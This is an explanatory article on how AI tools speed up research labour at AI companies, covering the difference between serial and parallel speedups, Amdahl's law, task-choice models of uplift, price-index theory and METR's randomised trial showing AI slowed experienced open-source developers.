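# How much AI assistance speeds up serial research labour, and why expert estimates differ

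## What a serial labour speedup is

A serial labour speedup measures how much AI tools add to a research organisation's work. A speedup of 3 means the tools help as much as having every researcher think, write, code and meet three times faster. Forecasters mostly estimate it for the companies that build the leading AI models, because AI that helps their researchers may bring more capable models sooner. Estimates published in 2026 for one of these companies, Claude's developer Anthropic, ranged from about 1.5 to about 10.

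The low estimate dates from April and the high one from November, and Anthropic's models improved in between, so some of the gap may reflect real change. But people also use "productivity" to mean several quantities that differ even for the same people in the same week.

### The indifference test

In April 2026 Anthropic published a document on its model Mythos Preview that included a staff survey estimating the productivity gain at about four times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that outsiders could not tell what had gone up fourfold. His reply, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, offers one straightforward reading. Suppose the company could give up AI assistance, or keep only the AI of 2020, and in return all its technical staff would get four hours of work out of every hour, at their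 usual quality and without burning out. If the company would be indifferent between this trade and keeping its current AI, its serial labour speedup is 4. In general, the speedup is the number of hours of work per hour that would make the company indifferent.

Greenblatt calls a serial labour speedup "serial labor acceleration". Kwa (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's code output, defines "serial researcher uplift" the same way. Kwa is a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

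The trade covers everything people do at work, including meetings, but leaves the computers as they are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold speedup to a time warp bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. A test run that takes one night on the company's machines would still take one night outside the bubble, but would feel like ten nights to the researcher inside. So a company with a tenfold serial labour speedup does not make discoveries ten times as fast. According to Greenblatt, that would require its experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, to grow tenfold too.

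The baseline is a company with no AI, so the speedup is larger than the gain from any one new model. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the speedup for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.4 at the start of the year and around 1.6 by the beginning of April. By these estimates, better models, tools and habits made the engineers about 14 percent faster over those three months.

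On both sides of the trade, people may work on whatever is most useful to the company. With AI they can take on jobs that nobody would do by hand, and without it they would go back to jobs that suit fast but unaided people. The company also has to weigh AI's drawbacks against its benefits. Greenblatt notes in *My picture of the present in AI* that code written with AI is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody understands well how it fits into the larger system. A company that spends a day each week repairing such code would accept a smaller X.

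Nobody observes a serial labour speedup directly, because no company can make the trade. Every figure for it is either a judgement or an inference from something people can count. Greenblatt called his April figure for Anthropic, about 1.55, a guess with low confidence and low precision.

### Other quantities that go by the same name

Greenblatt separates the serial labour speedup from three other things that "productivity uplift" might mean. The first is the parallel labour speedup, which is the factor by which the company would have to grow its staff, if it had no AI, to match its present situation. This assumes the new staff have the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as the existing staff. The second is how much slower the company would have been at doing exactly last week's work without AI. The third is the share of the work, or of the code, that AI produces.

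A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A team of ten researchers each work a 40-hour week, 400 hours in all. Each study takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, so without AI they finish ten studies a week. With AI, the coding takes 5 hours and the other work still takes 20, so each study takes 25 hours and the team could finish sixteen a week. Instead, it finishes fifteen and spends the remaining 25 hours having AI build dashboards and extra charts. These would have taken 500 hours by hand, and nobody would have built them that way. They are worth about as much to the team as one more study.

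The team then produces the equivalent of sixteen studies instead of ten, so people without AI would have to work 1.6 times faster to match it. But redoing the week's work without AI would take 2.75 times as long as the 400 hours the team worked. Fifteen studies at 40 hours each would take 600 hours, and the dashboards and charts would take another 500, for a total of 1,100. If AI also wrote 95% of the lines of code, all the figures below apply to the same team in the same week.

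| Quantity | Value for the invented team |
|---|---|
| Serial labour speedup | 1.6 |
| Parallel labour speedup | about 2 |
| Slowdown if the team redid last week's work without AI | 2.75 |
| Share of code that AI wrote | 95% |
| Task speedup on the coding for a study | 4 |
| Task speedup on dashboards and charts | 20 |

The gap between 1.6 and 2.75 comes entirely from the dashboards and charts, which took AI little time but would have taken people a lot, and which were worth little. For real engineers the gap may be much larger. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that redoing current work without AI might take 3 to 20 times as long, at a time when he put the serial speedup for engineering at 1.6. He attributes this partly to low-value extras like the invented team's, and partly to work that people lack the skill to do alone. A researcher who has never programmed a graphics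 chip at a low level might need weeks to redo what AI did in an afternoon, and the answer to the "redo it" question then includes the time spent learning how.

The share of code written by AI is even harder to turn into a speedup. A team whose AI writes 95 percent of its code does not necessarily work twenty times faster, because the team spends most of its hours on things other than writing code. People also spend time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is not clear how much of the resulting work to credit to the AI. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff reported speedups of only 20 to 40 percent when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed. The total amount of code produced can also overstate the speedup. By spring 2026, the average Anthropic engineer's daily code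 output had risen to eight times its earlier level, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Why ten times the staff is worth less than ten times the speed

Some research work is easy to divide, such as checking ten batches of data, which ten people can do at once in a tenth of the time. Much of it has to be done in sequence, because a researcher needs Monday's result before deciding what to try on Tuesday. Adding nine colleagues does not produce Monday's result any sooner, but a researcher who works ten times faster gets through the thinking and coding in the sequence ten times faster. New colleagues also have to learn the project and then keep one another informed, and speeding up one researcher avoids this extra work.

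A common way to quantify this is to assume that n times the staff gives a speedup of n^λ, with λ below 1. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies of different sizes and speeds. Their comparison amounts to an exponent of 0.7 as a company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. Ten times the staff gives about 5 times the speed at an exponent of 0.7, and about 2 times at 0.3. They did not measure these exponents, and meant them as a fairly harsh allowance for the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of people, but few would dispute that adding staff brings diminishing returns in speed.

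The same formula converts a serial speedup into a parallel one. If we apply the exponent of 0.7 to the invented team, its serial speedup of 1.6 corresponds to nearly twice the staff, which the table gives as "about 2". A serial speedup of 10 would correspond to about 27 times the staff at an exponent of 0.7, and to more than 2,000 times at 0.3. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold by hiring any number of people. Mistaking a parallel figure for a serial one therefore makes the AI seem more useful than it is, and the error grows with the figure.

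Survey respondents do not seem to distinguish the two. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and also how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, for the reasons above, but did not clearly find them. If respondents give similar answers to both questions, a survey's wording is weak evidence of which quantity they had in mind.

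### What research labour consists of, and Amdahl's law

The indifference test applies to all of a researcher's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which for large ones means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results and get new ideas from them. Besides these four activities, researchers spend time on writing and meetings, as people in any organisation do.

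AI does not speed up all research labour equally. Greenblatt estimated the speedup at Anthropic in April 2026 at about 1.75 for research engineering alone, against 1.55 for research labour as a whole. In *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering includes typing code, deciding which features to build, planning how the code should fit together and meeting other engineers. The speedup for coding alone can therefore differ from the speedup for engineering, and both can differ from the speedup for research labour as a whole.

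Amdahl's law is the simplest way to get from a speedup on part of the work to a speedup on the whole. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the underlying point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors. Let f be the share of working time, before AI, that goes on tasks AI helps with, and let s be the speedup on those tasks. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − f) + f/s hours, and so

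speedup on the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, then f is 0.5 and s is 10. What used to take an hour now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 hours, so the overall speedup is about 1.8. Making the same half a hundred times faster raises this only to 1.98. The overall speedup can't exceed 2, however fast that half becomes, because the other half still takes 30 minutes. For the invented team, half the work went four times faster, so the overall speedup was 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. Half is also a reasonable figure for real researchers. Kwa uses it as the share of time that AI researchers spent coding before AI because it is roughly the median of what people told him, though he is quite unsure of it.

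When research involves several kinds of work, dividing each kind's share of the old time by its speedup and adding the results gives the fraction of the old time now needed. Suppose coding took 50 percent of the old week and goes ten times faster, running and reading experiments took 20 percent and goes three times faster, writing took 10 percent and goes twice as fast, and choosing questions and sitting in meetings took the remaining 20 percent and goes no faster. Work that used to take an hour now takes about 0.37 hours, a speedup of 2.7. Choosing questions and sitting in meetings now take up more than half of the week.

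The f in Amdahl's law is a share of the hours people worked before they had AI, which is easy to confuse with a share of today's hours. If half of today's hours go on tasks that AI makes ten times faster, redoing today's work by hand would take 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as long. "AI makes half my work ten times faster" can therefore mean a speedup of 1.8 if the half is measured in pre-AI hours, or 5.5 if it is measured in today's. The 1.8 is the uplift on old tasks, the mix people would do if they had no AI, and the 5.5 is the uplift on new tasks, the mix they choose once they have it.

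Amdahl's law requires that AI help with more than nine tenths of the original hours to produce an overall speedup of 10. Coding alone doesn't take up that many hours, so either AI also does much of the deciding, reading and writing, or the assumption behind the law is wrong.

Amdahl's law assumes that every finding needs the same amount of each kind of work as before, which is probably too strict. A researcher who can now produce code quickly can try five versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon thinking about which one to try. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Amdahl's law is the case where this elasticity is zero, meaning that no input can replace another. In the middle case that Kwa models, where code can partly replace other work, a tenfold speedup on half the time gives an overall speedup of about 3.2, compared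 with 1.8 under Amdahl's law. So two people could agree on how much AI speeds up coding and how much of the job coding used to be, and still differ by a factor of nearly two on the serial labour speedup.

### From a single task to the pace of AI progress

Published figures often concern something further along than the researchers' own work. The quantities form a chain:

task speedup → serial labour speedup → algorithmic progress → overall AI progress

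Amdahl's law, or some looser version of it, covers the step from tasks to labour. The next step is from labour to algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same computing power. This progress also depends on experiment compute. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, computers run the tests, and each limits how useful the other can be. Speeding up researchers without adding computers therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by a smaller proportion. In the last step, to overall AI progress, the gain shrinks again, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, and that improvement does not depend on how fast anyone codes.

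Using rough weights for each input, Greenblatt calculated that a serial labour speedup of 4 would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster and overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster. He believed the actual speedup was lower. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimates a serial speedup of 1.6 for engineering and a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.2 for overall AI progress.

Some estimates seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of 2. Kwa concluded in July that coding agents alone had probably given Anthropic's researchers a speedup of more than 2. He sees no conflict, because Anthropic was estimating the pace of progress and he was estimating labour. His simplest model gives a labour speedup of 2.83. On Greenblatt's weights, that makes research progress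 1.77 times faster, and the effect on overall progress would be smaller still.

The estimate of about 10 comes from following the chain from right to left, from overall progress back to research labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra reasoned that if AI had doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up algorithmic progress somewhat more, perhaps 2 to 3 times, and research labour much more, perhaps 4 to 9 times. She then raised the figure to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes more labour.

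| Link in the chain | What it compares | A published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Time for a task without AI and with it | 3 to 10 on many engineering and research tasks, April 2026 (*My picture of the present in AI*) |
| Serial labour speedup | Present output and that of unaided but faster people | 1.55 at Anthropic, April 2026 (Greenblatt) |
| Algorithmic progress | Pace at which methods improve with AI's help and without it | 2 to 3 at Anthropic, November 2026 (Cotra) |
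| Overall AI progress | Pace at which models improve from all causes, now and earlier | About 2 at Anthropic, year to October 2026 (METR) |

Each step from serial labour speedup to overall progress shrinks differences and errors in the estimates, and each step back magnifies them. On Greenblatt's weights, overall progress at 1.5 times the old pace implies a serial labour speedup of about 2.8, while progress at twice the old pace implies 5.3. Two observers who disagree mildly about how fast the models are improving can therefore disagree by a factor of nearly two about the labour speedup, even if they agree on what researchers do all day.

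## Why faster tasks do not mean equally more valuable work

If a researcher spends half the week coding, both with and without AI, a tenfold speedup on coding gives an uplift of 1.8 on old tasks and 5.5 on new tasks. The gain in the value of the work is between these figures and depends on how the researcher uses the freed hours. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a short mathematical note for METR, shows how the three quantities relate.

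### A model of choosing tasks

In the model, a person divides a fixed number of hours, T, among tasks that each take a known time, and picks the mix that produces the most value. Value can be anything the person wants more of, such as profit or finished papers. When AI cuts the time that some tasks take, the person switches from the old tasks to new ones. Some of the new tasks may not involve AI, since a researcher can use the hours saved on coding to read or talk to colleagues.

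Write H₀ for the hours that a mix of tasks takes without AI, and H₁ for the hours it takes with AI. The three uplifts are then

uplift on old tasks = H₀(old tasks) / H₁(old tasks)

uplift on new tasks = H₀(new tasks) / H₁(new tasks)

uplift in value = value of new tasks / value of old tasks

and Cunningham and Whitfill's central result is that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

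The proof relies mainly on people choosing the better of two available options. It also assumes that the person always uses all T hours, and that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value.

An uplift of 1.5 on old tasks illustrates the left-hand inequality. With AI, the old tasks take only T/1.5 hours, so the person could do 1.5 times as much of every old task in T hours and produce 1.5 times the old value. Since the person picks the new tasks instead, those must be worth at least that much.

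For the right-hand inequality, suppose the uplift on new tasks is 4. Without AI, the new tasks would take 4T hours, so in T hours the person could have done a quarter of each, for a quarter of their value. The person chose the old tasks instead, so the old tasks were worth at least a quarter as much as the new ones. The uplift in value is therefore at most 4. Both arguments work for any numbers.

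### A researcher's week in numbers

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week writing memos on what to try next, running experiments and making charts. AI does not speed up the memos, but it makes the experiments four times faster and the charts twenty times faster.

| Task | Hours each without AI | Number a week without AI | Hours each with AI | Number a week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
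| Experiment | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Chart | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 80 |

The value of a researcher's week is memos^0.5 × experiments^0.4 × charts^0.1. With this formula, the best plan is always to spend half the hours on memos, 40 percent on experiments and 10 percent on charts, however long each takes. AI therefore changes how much the researcher produces but not the best way to divide the hours.

With AI, the old memos would take 20 hours, the old experiments 4 hours and the old charts 12 minutes, a total of 24.2 hours. The uplift on old tasks is therefore 40 / 24.2, or about 1.65. Without AI, the new tasks would take 20 + 64 + 80 = 164 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 164 / 40 = 4.1. The uplift in value is 4^0.4 × 20^0.1, or about 2.35. Charts would take nearly half of the 164 hours, but making twenty times as many charts raises the value of the week by only about 35 percent.

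If AI made every task three times faster, all three uplifts would be 3. They differ only when AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and they differ more as the speedups become more uneven. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, the companion post to the mathematical note, gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. When AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the uplift is 1.33 on old tasks and 1.5 on new ones. When it makes them five times faster, the uplifts are 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. The two time-based figures are therefore a decent guide to value only while AI helps modestly, and become unreliable when it makes some tasks much faster.

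### What breaks the ordering

The proof depends on the assumption that twice as much work is worth twice as much. Suppose the value of the researcher's week were instead the square root of the formula above, so that each extra experiment or memo added less than the one before. The researcher would make the same choices, and both time-based uplifts would not change. But the ratio of new value to old would fall to 1.53, which is below the uplift on old tasks.

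For faster tasks to produce more value, people also have to spend the saved time on work. A researcher who did the old tasks in 24.2 hours and rested for the other 15.8 would have an uplift on old tasks of 1.65 but produce no more value for the employer. Something like this may be common in ordinary jobs. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that those who had used generative AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time. The correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. Both measures are self-reported and cover a whole national workforce, so they are weak evidence of how staff at an AI company behave, but they do show that nobody should assume saved time goes back into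 work.

METR gives other reasons the ordering can fail. People divide their time according to the speedups they believe they get, which may be wrong. They may also spend time on a tool that slows them down now because they expect to benefit later. Employers find it hard to reward precisely the most valuable work. A researcher who moves ten hours a week from experiments to charts because making charts feels productive will have a higher uplift on new tasks but may produce less value than before. METR notes that large enough shifts of this kind could even push the uplift on new tasks below the uplift on old ones.

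### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people would never have done without AI because it took too long, but now do a lot of because AI makes it quick. The term comes from a comparison in Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, between making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota and making all cars cheaper. A Toyota driver who switches to the newly cheap Cadillac gets a better car, but gains less than the old price difference because they never thought the Cadillac was worth that much extra.

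Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from personal software. One of them began building apps for himself when Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had also cut the time needed, but not by enough for him to bother. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like an enormous rise in productivity. Yet he had written almost no personal software before, and they take this as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort once needed to build them.

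Suppose a dashboard takes 30 hours to build by hand and 15 minutes with AI, and a researcher would build it only if it took less than an hour. The dashboard is then worth about as much as an hour of the researcher's other work, so building it with AI gains 45 minutes. The uplift on new tasks counts it as a saving of 29 hours and 45 minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill show the general case as a demand curve, with the hours a task takes in place of its price. The true gain is the area under the curve between the new time per task and the old one. Multiplying the time saved per task by the old number of tasks underestimates this gain, and multiplying it by the new number overestimates it. For a Cadillac task, the old number is close to zero and the new one is large, so the overestimate can exceed the true gain by any factor.

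A few such hours can distort the figure for a whole week. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

The people whose speedup is in question often seem to do work that they would not do without AI. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) looked closely at eight pull requests by one staff member. The person would not have done about three and a half of them without AI, and these made up about 47 percent of the hours that all eight would have taken by hand. Not all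 of this extra work was low in value, since Anthropic's staff included tests and documentation in it as well as dashboards. But the hours it would have taken by hand are a poor measure of its worth. METR therefore treats its time-saving factors, which ran from about 1.5 to about 13 for seven staff members, as a soft upper limit on their productivity gain. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of how long engineers on OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have needed for their work unaided, because without AI they would have built less or built it differently.

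### Price indices and Hulten's theorem

Economists faced this problem long before AI, when measuring the cost of living. If we treat hours as money, tasks as goods and the time a task takes as its price, then AI lowers some prices. A statistician can measure the fall by comparing old and new prices for either the basket of goods people used to buy or the basket they buy now. The old basket understates the benefit because it leaves out people's ability to switch to goods that have become cheaper. The new basket overstates it because people would not have bought that basket at the old prices. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under the same kind of assumptions as above, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two measures.

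Cunningham illustrates the gap with an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. People spent almost nothing on gold before the invention, so measured by what they bought then, they gain almost nothing. But if they now spend 1 percent of their income on gold, everything they now buy would have cost about twice their income at the old prices. Measured by their current purchases, they are about twice as rich.

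Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, is a popular shortcut that avoids choosing between baskets. It holds that, for a small improvement in one task, the percentage gain in total output equals the share of time spent on that task multiplied by the percentage improvement in it. The calculation doesn't require knowing how people will rearrange their time, because the rearrangement hardly matters after a small change. For example, making half of a person's work 1.1 times faster raises output by between 4.8 and 5.0 percent for any elasticity of substitution from 0 to 2.

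With large improvements the rearrangement matters a great deal. Let f and s stand for the old time share and the speedup, as in Amdahl's law, and ε for the elasticity of substitution between this task and the rest. For a constant elasticity, Cunningham derives

output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − f) + f × s^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

At ε = 0 this formula is Amdahl's law, so it gives the uplift on old tasks. As ε approaches 1, it becomes s^f, which is Hulten's rule applied to the logarithm of the speedup. The researcher with the memos and charts has an elasticity of 1, so the rule gives the exact answer for that week: 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.1 × ln 20 is about 0.854, and e^0.854 is about 2.35. For other elasticities the rule can be badly wrong, as Cunningham's figures show for a task that takes a tenth of a person's time and becomes five times faster.

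| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tenth is the share before AI | Gain if the tenth is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Hulten's rule gives 17.5 percent at every elasticity. When the tasks are substitutes (an elasticity above 1), people move hours towards the faster task, so the estimate is too low if it uses the old time share and too high if it uses the new one. When the tasks are complements (an elasticity below 1), people move hours away from the faster task because they need more of the other tasks to go with it, so the old share gives too high an estimate and the new share too low. In his draft, Cunningham states this pattern for a cruder estimate, f × (s − 1), but his table supports it only for the logarithmic version. With the old time share, the cruder estimate is 40 percent here, which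 is correct at an elasticity of 2 and too high at any lower one.

Cunningham guesses that AI is mostly a substitute, speeding him up on things he would otherwise not spend time on. He gives the example of using ChatGPT for five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. If he had always spent five minutes a day on literature reviews, the elasticity would be 1, and the formula above would put his gain at about 5 percent, even though he seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If he used to spend no time on them, the gain could be smaller still.

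A researcher who knew the time shares before and after AI could work out the elasticity, but a single elasticity may not be enough, because people's responsiveness can vary with the price. For example, people would hardly respond to a fall in the price of gold until it became cheap enough to replace steel. Cunningham therefore suggests tracing how people's choices change with the time a task takes, for instance by making them solve a one-minute puzzle before each use of AI and seeing which uses they drop.

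The same difficulty affects estimates for whole economies. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year over a decade. As METR explains the calculation, people use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of work by wages, those tasks take 80 percent less time, and 0.11 × ln 5 gives a total gain of around 17 percent. METR thinks this is probably too high, even though using time shares from before AI should, if anything, make it too low. The 11 percent covers broad groups of tasks, such as translating documents, but the 80 percent applies only to the particular requests people sent to Claude. If someone has Claude translate paragraphs they would once have left untranslated, this adds a fivefold speedup to the data, though the translation they already did may have become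 little faster.

### Three hard cases

A dashboard that nobody needed has no effect on the uplift on old tasks and raises the uplift on new tasks, perhaps a lot. Its effect on the uplift in value depends on whether the researcher was right to build it. If they were, the dashboard was worth at least the minutes it took. Kwa uses this reasoning to estimate a minimum value for marginal code at METR, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Most staff write such code less than 25 times faster with AI, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their core coding. If nobody ever opens the dashboard, this minimum doesn't apply, and the time spent on it reduces the uplift in value.

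If a project was impossible without AI, the uplift on new tasks is infinite, because no number of hours would have been enough. The inequality still holds but no longer puts an upper limit on the uplift in value. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on server code built a complex user interface with Claude and told Anthropic that doing it alone would not have been possible. Cunningham and Whitfill's inference about the personal apps does not apply here, because it depends on the person having had a choice. We can infer that a task was worth less than a month of other work if someone could have done it in a month and chose not to, but this engineer had no such option. The uplift in value has to be judged directly, by comparing the result with what the engineer would otherwise have done. It may be very large, and a speedup calculated from old tasks would not include it.

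AI can also improve work without making it faster, which is the reverse of the unneeded dashboard. Suppose an engineer takes three hours to build a feature with or without AI, but with AI the three hours also include tests that would have taken another three by hand. The speedup is 2 if the tests count as part of the task, but there is none if only features count. Developers in a trial of AI tools told METR (2026) about differences of this kind in code quality, tests and documentation. These differences fit the model if tested and untested features are treated as different tasks, but there is no agreed way to divide work into tasks, so the two time-based uplifts depend partly on how the analyst divides it. The uplift in value doesn't depend on that choice, provided that someone can judge what the tests are worth. AI can also lower quality, in which case counting finished features overstates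 its usefulness.

### The nearest match to a serial labour speedup

Of the three, the uplift in value comes closest to a serial labour speedup, because both allow people to change what they work on. Without AI, the researcher with the memos and charts would need to work 2.35 times faster to do as well, the equivalent of fitting 94 hours of work into the week. The researcher would spend that time on about nine memos, five experiments and nine charts, but with AI produces four memos, eight experiments and eighty charts. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research saw this difference as a weakness of the serial measure, since people working at high speed without AI would still write less code than people with AI. The comparison concerns only the value of the two weeks, so the difference in output does not affect it, but does make it hard to judge, because nobody has observed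 what a researcher would produce at that speed without AI.

The uplift in value and the serial labour speedup differ when doubling the work does not double its value. In the version of the example with diminishing returns, AI raised the value of the week by a factor of only 1.53, but the researcher would have to work 2.35 times faster to produce the same value without AI, because a faster researcher runs into the same diminishing returns. Diminishing returns are likely in AI research, where people who work twice as fast still share the same computers. If "value" means research results, the uplift will then be smaller than the speedup. Kwa can treat the two as equal because his formulas assume that doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

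The model also describes one person, while a serial labour speedup applies to a whole organisation. METR calls individuals' gains in value a proxy for the effect on AI progress, partly because they leave out changes in how a company organises itself and research that AI does on its own. Individual gains also don't simply add up. For example, an engineer who uses AI to write twice as much code may gain a good deal of value while colleagues lose hours reviewing it, and the company's serial labour speedup includes those lost hours.

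## What controlled experiments measured

Measuring uplift requires knowing how long work takes without AI, which is usually a guess for people who now use AI every day. A randomised trial measures this time. The experimenter randomly chooses which tasks people may use AI for, so that the two sets of tasks differ on average only in the use of AI, and then compares how long they take. METR ran two such trials with open-source developers, who maintain freely available software. In early 2025, it found that AI slowed developers down and that they did not notice. When METR ran a second trial from August 2025, the trial missed so many developers and tasks that METR does not trust the result.

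### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on their own projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their projects, and the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. Defining the jobs before the coin flip matters because people using AI may write longer code or divide their work into more pieces, which would look like higher productivity if the trial counted lines or finished pieces.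 When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time.

Developers reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code. They usually recorded their screens too, so the times they reported could be checked. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the reported times.

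The developers completed 246 tasks. The 136 with AI took 34 percent longer on average than the 110 without it, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks with AI were also slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 for tasks that permitted it and 0 for the rest. The quantity e^β − 1 is then the proportional change in time between tasks that developers expected to be equally long without AI. It came to +19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. In terms of the task speedup, AI made these developers 0.84 times as fast.

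The interval only just excludes zero, and it does not cover how much the result might change with other developers and projects, which one trial cannot show. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, therefore uses the typical variation between trials in medicine and economics. It estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability that AI slowed such developers down on average, depending on the assumptions. With the variation found in economics, the true average could lie between 55 percent less time and 193 percent more. It is debatable whether trials of medicines or economic policies are a good guide to trials of coding tools, but the trial is clearly better evidence about these 16 people than about developers in general.

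### The perception gap

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 percent. After the study, they believed it had cut them by 20 percent. METR also asked outside experts for forecasts and paid more for accurate ones, but the experts were even further off.

| | Change in task time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
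| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because they would have overestimated by a factor of nearly 1.3 even if AI had lengthened tasks by only 2 percent, the favourable end of the confidence interval.

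They misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times tasks actually took, both with AI and without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings.

One possible reason is that AI makes work feel easier, and people who judge time by effort could mistake an easier task for a faster one. Some of the developers said that tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports an experiment with 24 short tasks, found that AI reduced mental effort on 17 of them but made people slower on five, such as naming the colour made by mixing white and black.

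The gap is a reason to doubt surveys in which people estimate their own speedup, but dividing every survey answer by 1.5 would be a mistake. That factor comes from 16 people, more than half of them new to Cursor, whose tools did not save them time. It may be larger or smaller for people who know their tools well and gain a lot from them.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Developers could choose not to use AI, so they could have stopped if they had known it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one cause of the slowdown. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five.

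Over-optimism was one cause of the slowdown. The others were that the developers knew their projects well, the projects were large, and the AI was unreliable and lacked information about the code. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had done before. It sometimes made strange changes in unrelated parts of a project, which developers then had to find and remove. Developers accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. The AI also lacked information that nobody had written down, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

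The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. But they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4 percent waiting for the AI, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that flaws in the trial had produced the result. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings checked, and the slowdown was still 21 percent among those who had completed all their tasks. It is less clear whether more practice with the tools would have helped. At first, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that person was faster with AI. A second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including both reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25 percent to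 about zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but they completed only about 15 tasks each on average, so the figures for individuals are very uncertain.

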